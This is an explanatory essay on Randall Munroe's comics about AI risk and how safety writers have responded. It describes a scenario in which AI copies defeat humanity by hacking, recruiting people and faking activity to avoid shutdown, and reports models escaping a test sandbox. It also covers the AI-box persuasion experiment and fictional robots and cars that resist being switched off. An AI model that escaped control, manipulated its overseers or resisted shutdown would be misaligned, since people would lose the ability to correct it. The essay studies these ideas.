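# Randall Munroe's views on AI risk and how AI safety writers have responded

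## Who Randall Munroe is and what shows Munroe's views on AI

Randall Munroe is an American cartoonist who draws xkcd, a stick-figure webcomic about science, computing and language, and writes *What If?*, a series of researched answers to readers' absurd questions. He has covered robots and AI since at least 2012, and he often returns to the idea that the people who control powerful machines are a greater worry than machines that rebel. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have quoted his comics for years. Some agree with that idea, and others think it gets the main danger wrong.

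Munroe grew up outside Richmond, Virginia, and left a job at NASA in 2006 to draw full time, according to Hachette's publisher biography, *Randall Munroe*. He told IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* in September 2019 that he has a degree in physics with a minor in mathematics and computer science. On the website of his comic, xkcd, Munroe says that he worked on robots at NASA's Langley Research Center and that the comic began as pages he scanned from old notebooks. The *What If?* books came out of readers' letters, many from people who had argued with a friend about Superman or skyscrapers and didn't want to bother a real scientist.

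In *Robot Apocalypse*, a *What If?* essay, Munroe calls himself "by no means an expert" but lists his relevant experience in robotics: an undergraduate project on robotic navigation, his NASA job, teenage years in the FIRST Robotics competition, bots he programmed to fight in virtual tournaments, and some homemade underwater vehicles. Much of this experience is with machines that have to find their way around. He does not mention machine learning, the method behind today's AI systems, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

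### The dangers in dispute

Arguments about AI risk depend on who, if anyone, controls the AI system when the harm happens. In misuse, people deliberately use an obedient AI system to cause harm. For example, a thief might have a chatbot write convincing letters that appear to come from a victim's bank. Making the chatbot more obedient wouldn't protect the victim, because it already does what the thief asks.

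Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot to keep its dirt sensor at zero, and the robot learns to put tape over the sensor. The robot acts without malice and does well by the only measure it has. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes the general problem by saying that really smart machines that obey us "will do exactly what we tell them to do; literally."

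Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot easily stop. The cleaning robot doesn't meet this definition because its owner can still unplug it, but a trading program would if it had copied itself to computers abroad and kept trading after its bank ordered it to shut down. Safety writers usually cite misalignment as the reason this might happen, so the two ideas often appear together, but plenty of misaligned software is only a nuisance. Films about killer robots also show loss of control, but they generally add a hatred of humanity that the safety argument doesn't depend on.

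Some technologies can be misused and can also escape human control. Autonomous weapons, for example, select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. A government could misuse a fleet of them by sending it against protesters, and commanders could lose control of a fleet that keeps firing after they recall it.

A person can take superintelligence seriously and still, like Munroe, fear an AI's owner more than the AI itself. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields, such as a single system that is a better investor, inventor and lawyer than the best people in each trade. Tegmark suggests that the owner of the first superhuman AI could use it to outsmart the stock markets, take out more patents than everyone else and fill the web with persuasive articles. In his example, the AI never disobeys, yet its owner ends up with "huge power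 over the destiny of humanity" that nobody voted for. Safety writers call this outcome power concentration, meaning that a small group gains lasting control over everyone else, here with the help of AI.

Most of the people who have used or disputed the comics come from three groups that overlap or quarrel with one another. Rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for discussing how to reason better. Many of the arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe were developed there, and they are usually about humans losing control of AI. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good. Some work on malaria or farm animals, but the movement also funds and staffs much AI safety work, and many of its members read and write on LessWrong.

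AI ethics writers are researchers and critics who focus on present harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable power. A typical concern would be police relying on face recognition software that misidentifies dark-skinned people more often. Many of these writers regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction that is convenient for the companies that sell AI. Safety writers tend to answer that a danger can be real even if it hasn't arrived yet. Munroe's biography on the xkcd site mentions no tie to any of these groups.

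### Which statements count as Munroe's own

Almost everything Munroe has published about AI is a joke, and cartoonists don't believe all their jokes. What readers can infer about his opinions from a comic depends a good deal on who is speaking in it.

The best evidence of Munroe's views is what he says in his own voice. He speaks this way in the captions of a few comics, such as *Robot Future*, where he labels the part of the future that worries him, and often in the title text, the line that appears when a reader hovers over a comic. He described how he writes these lines in Data Stories' *xkcd or the art of data storytelling with web cartoons*, a podcast interview that FlowingData's *Randall Munroe of xkcd on Data Stories* recommended in November 2019. He assumes that most people never see the title text, so he writes it only after finishing the comic and never tries to make it the punchline.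 That leaves him freer to use it for a plain remark. In the title text of an xkcd graph of how much he has understood about orbits over the years, for example, he admits that his NASA job "didn't actually involve any orbital mechanics." Other title texts are only jokes, so each one has to be judged separately.

The title text of xkcd's *Robots* makes a point that the drawing doesn't. Munroe drew the comic in February 2018, after Boston Dynamics released a video of a robot opening a door. In the transcript on explain xkcd's *1955*, a character whom fans call Megan observes that people see a robot open a door and at once assume they are in "mortal peril." She suggests it would make more sense to say that the robots are all going to die. Her friend replies that violently overreacting to a perceived threat doesn't sound like humans. The dialogue is about human panic and violence, and Munroe turns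 to ownership only in the title text, where he tells readers to "be nervous about the people with the resources to build them." With the title text, the fear is justified but misdirected. A reader who saw only the dialogue could easily conclude that Munroe finds robots harmless and the fear of them silly.

The next piece of evidence is the *What If?* essay on a robot uprising, which Munroe wrote in his own voice and at much greater length than any comic. But a reader supplied the question, and the answer depends on a premise. In Mindscape's *Randall Munroe on Imagining What If...?* (2022), he told the physicist Sean Carroll that he doesn't worry about how a situation came about, but takes it as given and lets "normal physics take over." The robot essay assumes no technology beyond that of its day. It is therefore decent evidence of what Munroe thought the machines of 2012 could do to us,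 but not of how likely he thought it was that later machines would turn on anyone. Boing Boing's *Howto survive a robot uprising* (2012) called him "rather sanguine" about the prospect and gave the uselessness of existing robots as the reason.

Lines that Munroe gives to characters are even weaker evidence of his views, since a character may be meant to be wrong. His best-known comic is about someone who cannot let a stranger's mistake on the internet go, and he told Mindscape that he drew it partly to "call myself out." After he invented the word "malamanteau" for another comic, readers fought over whether it should have a Wikipedia article. Munroe told Grammar Girl, a podcast about language, that he thought it shouldn't, because he had defined it only "within the fictional world of the comic." Similarly, a comic in which a computer wakes up and behaves kindly shows that he found the idea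 funny or appealing, but not whether he expects it to happen.

The last kind of evidence is what fans infer. The usual place to look up an xkcd comic is explain xkcd, a wiki on which volunteers transcribe each comic, date it and explain the references. The transcripts are very useful, and anyone can check the dates against xkcd's own archive, but the explanations can go beyond what Munroe said. On *1968*, the wiki's page about *Robot Future*, the editors compare that comic with *Judgment Day*, in which newly sentient machines prevent war, and two other comics about AI. They conclude that Munroe "thus states" that our own actions will have us in trouble long before any sentient AI could take control. He didn't state that. He names a worry in *Robot Future*, and the editors turned it into a forecast by drawing partly on fiction. The forecast may be a good guess at what he thinks, but it has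 no more authority than any other reader's guess.

### The interviews

Interviews with Munroe mostly don't clarify what his jokes leave open. Four long ones, with IEEE Spectrum (September 2019), Mindscape (September 2022), TED (October 2022) and the Union of Concerned Scientists (November 2024), contain no remark by him on AI risk.

A few interviews with Munroe came close to the subject of AI. IEEE Spectrum brought up a chapter of his book *How To* in which the tennis champion Serena Williams knocks a drone out of the air with her serve, but the conversation moved on to his sense of humour. In TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022), the host, Steven Johnson, opened by naming the future of the "artificial intelligence revolution" as the kind of question his show takes on, but then asked Munroe about geysers, a lawsuit for two undecillion dollars and how big a smartphone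 would be if it ran on vacuum tubes. TIME's *Randall Munroe Draws His Own Conclusions*, from the publication of *Thing Explainer*, includes questions about whether xkcd is art and his favourite geological period, but none about AI.

Munroe's comments on AI, broadly understood, were about its use as a tool, not its dangers. In the 2019 Data Stories interview, he recalled wanting software that could follow the characters through a film and chart who was with whom. Face recognition "wasn't there" and text recognition wasn't much better, so for about ten years he thought the project was close to impossible. Then he drew the chart for *The Lord of the Rings* by hand over a weekend. In 2022, he said on Mindscape that he had used a language-processing library to search Wikipedia for article titles that can be sung to the *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* theme.

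Munroe's silence in the first three interviews is very weak evidence of his views. They took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when few people thought to ask a cartoonist on a book tour about AI, and nobody asked him what he was afraid of.

The fourth is more informative. At the end of the Union of Concerned Scientists (2024) podcast, produced by an American science advocacy group, the host, Jess Phoenix, asked Munroe the open question she asks all her guests, "why are you concerned?" He began with the "unimaginable scope of time and space," which he said doesn't fit into his brain, and then settled on climate change. He said he spends a lot of time worrying about it, and described opening the daily carbon dioxide readings from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and following how fast people adopt solar power. AI did not come up, although the public excitement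 over chatbots was by then two years old.

That answer is some evidence that climate change ranks higher with him, though the setting favoured it. Munroe himself remarked on how much the organisation does to communicate about the climate, and a guest there might well name the host's own cause. The answer doesn't show that he had stopped worrying about who controls AI. He also gave it in November 2024, so it can't reflect his view of the far more capable systems released since. He has given other interviews besides these four, including one with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on Behind the Tech (2022). A clear statement about AI in any of those would outweigh the lack of one in these four.

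Munroe's answer to Phoenix's follow-up question, about what he was doing about his concern, is more helpful for understanding the comics. He said that he tries not to lecture, because people dislike it and it seldom works. He prefers to show people the things that concern him "and then let them decide how they feel about them." His example was a long chart of the Earth's temperature since the last ice age, which readers scroll through until the line bends sharply at the end. He had described a similar approach to Data Stories in 2019, saying that he waits until he has an important point that people aren't noticing, and then looks for a way to get it across.

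If Munroe works the same way on AI, he leaves the argument out of his AI comics on purpose, and their shortness is no sign that he doesn't mean them. But the comparison is also a reason not to rely on the comics too heavily. Munroe thought about the temperature chart on and off for two years and talked to leading climate scientists, because he wanted to be able to justify every line in it. He doesn't describe taking that sort of trouble over an AI comic in any of these interviews.

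## Munroe's case that people are the danger, not rebellious machines

Munroe set out his view of AI most directly in xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018), a timeline that starts at "Now" and ends in question marks. He marks two events on it. First, AI becomes advanced enough to control "unstoppable swarms of killer robots." Later, it becomes self-aware and rebels against human control. Munroe labels the period between them "The part I'm worried about" and the period after the rebellion "The part lots of people seem to worry about." In the title text, as explain xkcd gives it, he adds that flying robots already kill people, and ends with "I worry about who the machines give power to."

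Munroe includes a machine rebellion on the comic's timeline, and a reader who thinks one is likely could still agree that the period before it will be frightening. He gives no dates, so that period could last a decade or a week. He also doesn't say who will command the swarms or for what purpose.

### The argument behind the jokes

Munroe made part of this point in 2009 in *More Accurate*, a parody of the *Terminator* films. In explain xkcd's transcript of the comic (*652*), a man with a shotgun tells Sarah Connor, the films' heroine, that a robot assassin is coming for her and that he will protect her. An explosion kills them both while he is still talking, and a flying robot hovers over the site. Munroe writes in the title text that "actual fleets of robot assassins" already patrol the skies.

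The wiki's editors object that people fly most of these drones by remote control or program them in advance. This fits an argument about owners, because a person is responsible for each strike, though it would be a serious flaw in an argument about rebellion. Munroe doesn't mention owners in *More Accurate*, but he introduced them in the title text of *Robots*, which xkcd published a month before *Robot Future*. In *Robots* he worries about the people who can afford to build the machines, and in *Robot Future* about the people who gain power from them. These may be different people, since a company can build a drone that only an army will use.

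Put together, the comics give roughly this argument:

1. Machines that kill people already exist.
2. An obedient machine adds to the power of whoever commands it.
3. Obedient machines will be able to kill on a huge scale before any machine can rebel.
4. People who gain that much power over others often abuse it.

Therefore, the people who command the machines will become a serious danger before rebellious machines do, and they would be a serious danger even if no machine ever rebelled.

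Munroe never states the fourth premise, but his argument needs something like it. The editors of explain xkcd supply it when they say that history is full of people who gained power and abused it. They also compare the comic with *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Munroe's only support for the third is the order in which he drew two marks on a line, and safety researchers disagree about whether misuse comes first. But the last part of the conclusion doesn't need the third premise, because if obedient killer robots are dangerous in the wrong hands, they stay dangerous whatever other machines do later.

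Tyrants have always needed soldiers, who can desert or refuse to fire on a crowd. That is the best reply to a sceptic who says that tyrants have always had weapons and that robots change little. A reader made a similar point in 2024 on explain xkcd's discussion page for *Robots*, writing that governments and billionaires could use robot armies to make it nearly impossible for people to rebel. Munroe has not made this argument, but it would explain why he worries about "unstoppable" swarms that are still under human control.

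Other comics fit the argument less neatly. In *Planning*, from June 2015, a woman asks why people are so comfortable giving Google and Facebook control over their lives. According to the transcript on explain xkcd's *1539*, her friend Megan replies that humans spread thousands of nuclear weapons across the world and then turned their attention elsewhere. Megan suggests that perhaps some big-picture planning is just happening on autopilot. In the title text, set ten years later, someone asks why people are so comfortable letting the two companies control the nuclear weapons. The danger in this comic still comes from people, but through inattention rather than malice.

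*New Robot*, from March 2019, is about careless builders. An engineer presents a floating robot that can set off lightning strikes. When someone asks what it is for, she hesitates and suggests search and rescue. According to the caption, this means the engineers have realised they "need a justification for our cool robot." Explain xkcd's *2128* connects the comic with Munroe's worry about military robots, and the title text does hint at a second robot project that will supply more people in need of rescue. Still, most of the joke is about engineers who build things because they can.

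The clearest counterexample is *AI Hiring Algorithm* (xkcd 2237), from December 2019. According to explain xkcd's transcript, a company finds that its hiring software gives past experience a weight of 0.0520 and enthusiasm for expanding the use of the software a weight of 783.5629, about 15,000 times as much. The software is misaligned because it selects people who will give it more influence, which nobody at the company seems to have wanted. Its owners discover the problem only by analysing the software. Munroe could evidently imagine an AI system gaining power against its owner's interests, at least for a joke.

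### The uprising of 2012

Munroe expresses his doubts about a robot uprising mostly in *Robot Apocalypse*, a 2012 *What If?* essay. A reader had asked how long humanity would last. Munroe answers that the revolution would end quickly because "Robots never, ever work right." He then replaces the usual film scenario with a narrower one, in which someone or something has reprogrammed all existing machines to attack people blindly, with no new technology. He doesn't say who did the reprogramming, but if it was a person, the uprising would be a case of misuse.

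The essay then goes through the machines by type. Experimental robots charge at the laboratory door and fall over. Those that can work a doorknob have trouble with the rubber threshold, and hours later most of the survivors are in nearby bathrooms attacking paper towel dispensers. Phones run up credit card bills or vibrate off kitchen tables to try to land on a toe. Factory robots are dangerous only to people within reach, who can leave. Fighting robots built for television can't climb onto a kitchen counter.

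Cars are a bigger problem, so Munroe estimates how many are moving at any one time. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of around 30 miles per hour, which comes to 100 billion hours. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of a little over 11 million cars on the road, which Munroe rounds to ten million. Their drivers would be in real danger, but he notes that they would still have a parking brake and a steering wheel mechanically linked to the wheels. Parked cars would mostly hit trees and telephone poles, because they couldn't find anyone. He expects the cars to take "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one."

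Munroe takes military drones and the computers used in nuclear command more seriously. He admits that the drones would be "pretty dangerous," though they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be stuck in their hangars. People have to turn the keys that launch nuclear weapons, but they rely on computers for information and orders, and "the computers talking to all those people can lie." He writes that some of these people would ignore a false order but others certainly wouldn't.

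This exception greatly weakens the reassuring part of the essay. All the other machines fail because they can't move well, find their targets or resupply themselves. The nuclear computers don't need to do any of this, because deceived humans do the physical work for them.

Munroe finds some hope only by changing the scenario so that the machines want to replace us, not merely destroy us. They would then have to survive, and a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that wrecks electronics. He imagines humans wiping out the machines with a few explosions in the upper atmosphere after the machines have doomed our civilisation. He closes by asking whether the computers have ever played tic-tac-toe, an allusion to the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer learns from that game that nobody can win a nuclear war.

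Journalists mostly repeated the comforting half of Munroe's argument. Smithsonian's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* quoted the passage about lying computers and still concluded that "you can probably stop worrying." In August 2012, Appel's *Bugs In The Robot Revolution* quoted a better response from a reader of the journalist Alex Knapp. The reader agreed that robots could do little harm directly, but argued that the best thing for hurting a human is another human, and that "machines can easily arrange that." Farms, power supplies and bank accounts depend on machines. If the machines stopped working, or set everyone's money to zero, people would soon be fighting each other for food. Munroe had dismissed the financial system with a joke that, judging from the headlines of the time, it might be more of a liability than an asset.

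Munroe's jokes about clumsy robots have aged worse than his points about fuel, missiles and storage. The editors of explain xkcd noted that a Boston Dynamics robot opened a door in 2018, which undercut his essay, though a reader there pointed out that the door had a lever, which is easier than a knob. The company's four-legged Spot robot now works on oil rigs and construction sites, according to the newsletter FutureParty. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers through American cities in driverless cars. These cars have to detect pedestrians to avoid them, so the claim that a car without a driver can't find anyone is no longer true of all cars. Driverless cars are still a tiny share of the cars on the road, and they need people to maintain them.

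None of this counts against Munroe's worry about the robots' owners, and it may even strengthen it. A robot that can't get through a door is as useless to a dictator as it is to a rebellious AI. The essay is reassuring because its robots work badly, so it becomes less convincing as robots improve. The comic *Robot Future* is frightening because its robots work well, and better robots make it more convincing.

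### Whether AI needs a body

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers a scenario much like Munroe's in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He writes for readers who accept that people might misuse AI but find the idea of AI itself going to war with humans "comical and wild." Like Munroe, he leaves aside why the machines would attack and asks who would win. But Munroe assumes the machines of 2012, while Karnofsky assumes AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.

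Karnofsky recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could defeat humanity through hacking, persuasion and invention. He then argues that AI systems no smarter than humans could also win, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and running a copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their number would grow.

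Even without bodies, these systems could trade on financial markets, operate military equipment remotely and recruit people through bribes, threats or lies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks most people would worry about that, even though nobody on the other planet could touch them.

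Karnofsky argues that unplugging the servers might not stop hostile AI systems, because human allies could rent other servers for them, or the systems could fake their activity so that a company believes they are still working for it. Both methods are easier if computer security is poor. In a footnote, he half-seriously cites another xkcd comic as evidence that Munroe thinks it is.

A recent incident makes part of this less speculative. According to Riemer and Peter (2026) in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during a cyber security test. The models reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was very far from a takeover, and the models were in the middle of a hacking exercise, but they did it without needing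 robots that could open doors.

Karnofsky's numbers depend on how much less computing power it takes to run a human-level system than to train one. His conclusion also requires many AI systems to cooperate against humans, including systems that people are relying on for help. He assumes this without arguing for it. If the systems instead served rival companies and governments, some could defend us against the others. He accepts that this balance of power answers many horror stories about AI, but says it fails if the AI systems share goals that humans don't.

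Karnofsky gives good reasons to think that robots' clumsiness won't protect us, but he doesn't show that the rebellion in *Robot Future* will happen. He thinks the first point is enough to justify worry, because few things could end civilisation if they "tried." Someone who shares Munroe's priorities could accept all of this and still ask who will be running the 300 million copies before any rebellion.

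### Harmless machines and all-purpose alarm

When machines do become independent in Munroe's comics, they often do no harm. In *Judgment Day*, from early 2016, newly sentient computers take control of the world's nuclear weapons and launch them into the sun. They take the weapons away from people who might use them, which reverses the scenario of *Robot Apocalypse*, from 2012, where computers trick people into launching the weapons. Posters in *xkcd Judgment Day*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, mainly complained about the physics, because sending something out of the solar system takes less energy than sending it into the sun.

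In *Singularity*, from April 2016, the machines leave. The title refers to the moment when AI begins to improve itself beyond human understanding, which Munroe treats as the Christian Rapture for computers. In the transcript on explain xkcd's page *1668*, a man's laptop floats off his desk, saying "So long, suckers!", and won't let him print his file. His phone stays behind because it "was not a true believer," and the man goes to look for a book. Munroe is making fun of people who await the singularity with religious hope or dread, and doesn't say what a powerful AI would do.

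*Superintelligent AIs*, from June 2022, comes closest to a theory. Three floating AIs talk over one another about the Turing test, an AI in a box and a runaway trolley with three tracks. According to the caption on explain xkcd's *2635*, this "shouldn't have been a surprise," since AI researchers created them. The joke is that AI systems take after their makers, so people again matter more than machines. But these makers are dull but harmless, and they passed on their interests unintentionally. In the title text on xkcd's *Superintelligent AIs*, Munroe reverses a line from *Jurassic Park* and teases scientists for being too preoccupied with whether they should to ask whether they could.

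These three comics are jokes, so they are weak evidence that Munroe expects AI to be kind. His comics on the AI-box experiment and Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which safety writers have discussed more, are harder to read as reassurance.

Munroe is also impatient with vague alarm about technology in general. In his xkcd comic *Insight*, he offers a sentence that will make anyone sound wise about any invention, a question about whether we should consider the consequences before "blithely giving this technology such a central position in our lives." Gizmodo's *How to Sound Just the Right Kind of Concerned About Google Glass* quotes it in full. According to the comic's title text, listeners fill in whatever they already fear, then give the speaker credit for addressing it.

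In a similar xkcd comic, *The Simple Answers to the Questions*, Munroe gives stock replies to the questions people ask about every new technology. He says it will destroy whole industries but not art. Asked whether it will cause widespread alienation, he answers, "We were already alienated." *On the xkcd Philosophy of Technology, Briefly*, a November 2013 post on the blog The Frailest Thing, called this attitude "cavalier." It objected especially to the answer about alienation, because pointing out that a problem is old is an easy way to dismiss it.

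This is a fair criticism of that comic but not of *Robot Future*. When Munroe says there that we already live in a world of flying robots killing people, he also points out that a problem is old, but he does so to make readers take it more seriously. His worry also narrowly passes the test he sets in *Insight*. "Who the machines give power to" could apply to printing presses, but he makes it more specific in the timeline above it, where he names the machines and what they would do.

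### Comics since ChatGPT

Munroe doesn't seem to have returned to the question of who controls AI since ChatGPT made it part of ordinary life. His 2025 comic about AI, *Disclaimer*, deals with a smaller problem. In the title text, which the forum thread *xkcd #3126* reproduces, Munroe responds to someone who thinks no human would write hundreds of carefully formatted words about Tom Bombadil and use "delve" twice. He tells them that they are, unfortunately, wrong.

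None of the 157 titles in explain xkcd's *Comics from 2024* mentions AI or robots, nor do any of the 72 in its *Comics from 2026*, which runs to *Messi*, number 3260. This is only weak evidence, because a title may not reveal a comic's subject. *Planning*, for example, is about Google, Facebook and nuclear weapons. But the comics in which Munroe clearly says that he fears the machines' owners, *Robots* and *Robot Future*, both date from early 2018, when AI that could hold a conversation was still mostly found in films.

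## How rationalist, effective altruist and AI ethics writers have used the comics

Munroe's November 2014 comic *AI-Box Experiment* caused the most argument among AI safety writers. In it, Munroe made fun of two ideas associated with the rationalist forum LessWrong, where members wrote 234 comments about the comic. A single line of title text started most of the argument.

### The AI that liked its box

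An AI box is a secure computer that lets people talk to a superintelligence but keeps it off the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, argued that a box isn't safe if anyone can talk to the AI inside, because it might persuade that person to release it. To test this, he played the AI against volunteers who thought a box would work and bet money that they wouldn't let him out. Some let him out, according to explain xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment*. He has refused to explain how he persuaded them, saying that there was no special trick and that anyone who read the transcripts might just conclude that his arguments wouldn't have worked on them.

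Even one success refutes the claim that no guard could ever be persuaded, but a handful of games can't show how often guards would be persuaded. The secrecy also invites suspicion. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one member wondered whether Yudkowsky had told the volunteers that a win for the AI would bring donations to AI research. Another thought this would break the rules, because it appeals to the volunteer rather than to the guard the volunteer is playing.

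In the comic, a man explains all this to Black Hat, a recurring xkcd character who enjoys causing trouble. Black Hat replies, "Cool. Let's open it," and shakes a small glowing star out of the box. The star says it liked the box and wants to go back. Black Hat refuses. The star fills the panel with light and repeats its demand in huge capitals, and he gives in at once.

Munroe reverses what the AI wants but keeps Yudkowsky's main point, since the AI still gets its way with a man who had just refused. (A reader on explain xkcd objected that the AI frightens Black Hat rather than persuading him.) The box also fails before the AI says anything, because a person feels like opening it. Yudkowsky's experiment couldn't test for this, because his volunteers all wanted to keep the box shut. This failure is close to Munroe's usual worry about people, though he may not have had it in mind here.

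Some researchers have seriously proposed building an AI with the goal of staying in its box. Explain xkcd cites a paper on "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions. It may be very hard to give an AI goals that are safe for acting in the world, and easier to give it the goal of staying put and answering questions.

One LessWrong member found the comic funnier after realising that an AI that wants to stay in its box might still want to take over the universe. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that an oracle that manipulates outside events so that it never has to leave "is not a very good Oracle design" and that it could set up a second AI outside to keep it in. A member called philh imagined the AI coming out for another ten minutes to start a chain of events that would destroy all life on Earth, after which nobody could open the box again.

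This exchange contains the best safety reasoning in the thread. A modest goal doesn't limit what an AI might do to achieve it. An AI whose only goal is to be left alone has a reason to disable anyone who might disturb it, which is why the star threatens Black Hat.

### The basilisk in the title text

In the title text, Munroe announces that he is helping to create an AI that will torture forever anyone who didn't mock "the Roko's Basilisk people." Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment that a LessWrong user named Roko posted in 2010. The argument goes roughly like this:

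1. A benevolent superintelligence would save a great many lives, so it would want people to build it as early as possible.
2. People alive today would work harder on it if they expected it to punish them for not helping.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to punish those who knew that it might one day exist and didn't help.
4. The threat can influence only people who have thought of it, so anyone who has read this argument is a likelier target.

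The fourth step explains the name, since the basilisk of legend kills people who merely look at it.

The third step is the weakest. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not helped, and torturing those who didn't would use resources without changing the past. Roko tried to get around this with decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory in which agents who can predict each other take account of the connection between their choices, even when neither choice causes the other. Two copies of the same program, for example, can cooperate because both will make the same choice. Roko supposed that the choices of a person today and a future AI could be connected in a similar way. If the person can predict whether the AI will carry out its threats, the AI gains by being the kind that does.

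But nobody today can predict a future superintelligence in that much detail, and an AI would do even better if people believed its threat and it never had to carry it out. People can also decide never to give in to blackmail, which removes the reason for threatening them.

Another member asked why anyone should fear this AI more than an imaginary one that rewards people for not helping. This is a standard objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. A defender replied that humans will build any future AI, so we know something about what it will want and the possibilities don't simply cancel out. Munroe's title text jokingly makes a similar objection. His AI is just like the basilisk, as explain xkcd's editors point out, except that it torments the opposite group, so someone who gives in to imaginary threats can't satisfy both.

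### The quarrel on LessWrong

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post from LessWrong in 2010 and banned the subject there for several years. By the time Munroe mentioned the basilisk, it was one of the things outsiders knew best about the site.

That is why the title text annoyed some members much more than the drawing did. A regular xkcd reader complained that many people would now first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside "an unimportant, extremely speculative idea" that Munroe had told them to laugh at. Someone replied that xkcd treats plenty of obscure problems this way. The first reader objected only to pairing a serious question with a much less worthwhile one, not to treating it lightly.

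The complaint had some basis. When members searched for the AI box, the first results were from Wikipedia and RationalWiki, a site very critical of LessWrong. RationalWiki's article also came first in searches for the basilisk, so curious xkcd readers would probably see the critics' version first. But as several members said, LessWrong was largely responsible for this, because its ban had kept its own users from explaining what they thought.

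Yudkowsky made things worse by posting a long reply on Reddit's xkcd forum that accused RationalWiki of spreading falsehoods about the affair. The moderators removed his post and most of the replies to it, citing their "Be nice" rule and noting that the comic hadn't mentioned RationalWiki. An edited version of the post later reappeared, along with much of the discussion.

Many LessWrong members thought Yudkowsky had handled it badly. One drafted a cheerful apology for him. Ilya Shpitser advised the forum to agree on a simple message and repeat it: the original response was an overreaction, it was reasonable to remove something that made some people anxious, and there is serious decision theory behind the silly example, as there is serious quantum mechanics behind Schrödinger's cat. Another member wanted to sell plush basilisks to raise money for Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence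 Research Institute (MIRI). Richard Kennaway took Yudkowsky's side and argued that setting out the facts clearly mattered more than anybody's reputation.

Yudkowsky made nearly the same joke about the basilisk as Munroe. He wrote in the thread that future superintelligences will simulate the people who talk about it and condemn them to "an eternity of forum posts about Roko's Basilisk."

Some members found the comic funny, some didn't, and one thought xkcd was always "horribly bad." Others were thinking about publicity. One member wrote that Munroe had put superintelligence in front of a huge audience, and that the chance to tell those people about MIRI's work was disappearing into "internet drama." Another wanted to direct visitors who had come to laugh at the basilisk to the forum's material on real problems. The thread mostly shows people who were tired of this subject and worried that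 it would put newcomers off, so it is poor evidence that rationalists can't take a joke.

After the ban ended, a LessWrong post called *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* corrected the most common errors. It pointed out that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument and that the site let almost anyone post. Roko thought that an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind might torture people who hadn't donated, and he concluded that nobody should build one. He wasn't trying to frighten people into donating. When a commenter objected that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob." RationalWiki said people used the basilisk to solicit money, but according to the post, nobody ever produced an example.

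The post also quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of the ban. He said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would publish it, not because he thought Roko was right. This is Yudkowsky's own account, written years later, but it is consistent with how few people defended the argument.

Munroe doesn't say whom he means by "the Roko's Basilisk people." Very few people believed the argument, but some had treated it as too dangerous to discuss. In either case he is laughing at one odd idea, so the title text is not a verdict on AI risk.

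### Asimov's laws in the wrong order

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws in the 1940s. A robot may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In *The Three Laws of Robotics* (December 2015), Munroe shortens the laws and works out what would happen under each of the six possible orderings. The table is based on the transcript in explain xkcd's *The Three Laws of Robotics*.

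| Order of priority | What Munroe draws | His label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't harm, obey, protect yourself | A note to see Asimov's stories | Balanced world |
| Don't harm, protect yourself, obey | A rover refuses to explore Mars because it would die | Frustrating world |
| Obey, don't harm, protect yourself | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |
| Obey, protect yourself, don't harm | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |
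| Protect yourself, don't harm, obey | A robot will build cars but vaporise anyone who tries to unplug it | Terrifying standoff |
| Protect yourself, obey, don't harm | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |

In 2024, a reader of explain xkcd noticed that the three hellscapes are exactly the orders in which obedience comes before not harming humans. The last two rows show this most clearly. In both, robots put their own survival first, but the result is a tense peace if not harming humans comes second and a war if obedience does. The reader concluded that evil humans are entirely to blame. Munroe doesn't give a reason for the wars, but the pattern fits his later comics, in which the danger is a machine that does whatever its owner wants.

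The standoff is closer to what safety researchers worry about, because the robot resists being switched off. In the title text of xkcd's *The Three Laws of Robotics*, Munroe extends this to self-driving cars. If you tell one to drive to a car dealership, presumably to trade it in, it locks the doors and politely asks how long humans take to starve. Unlike the robots in the hellscapes, the car has its own reason to hurt its owner.

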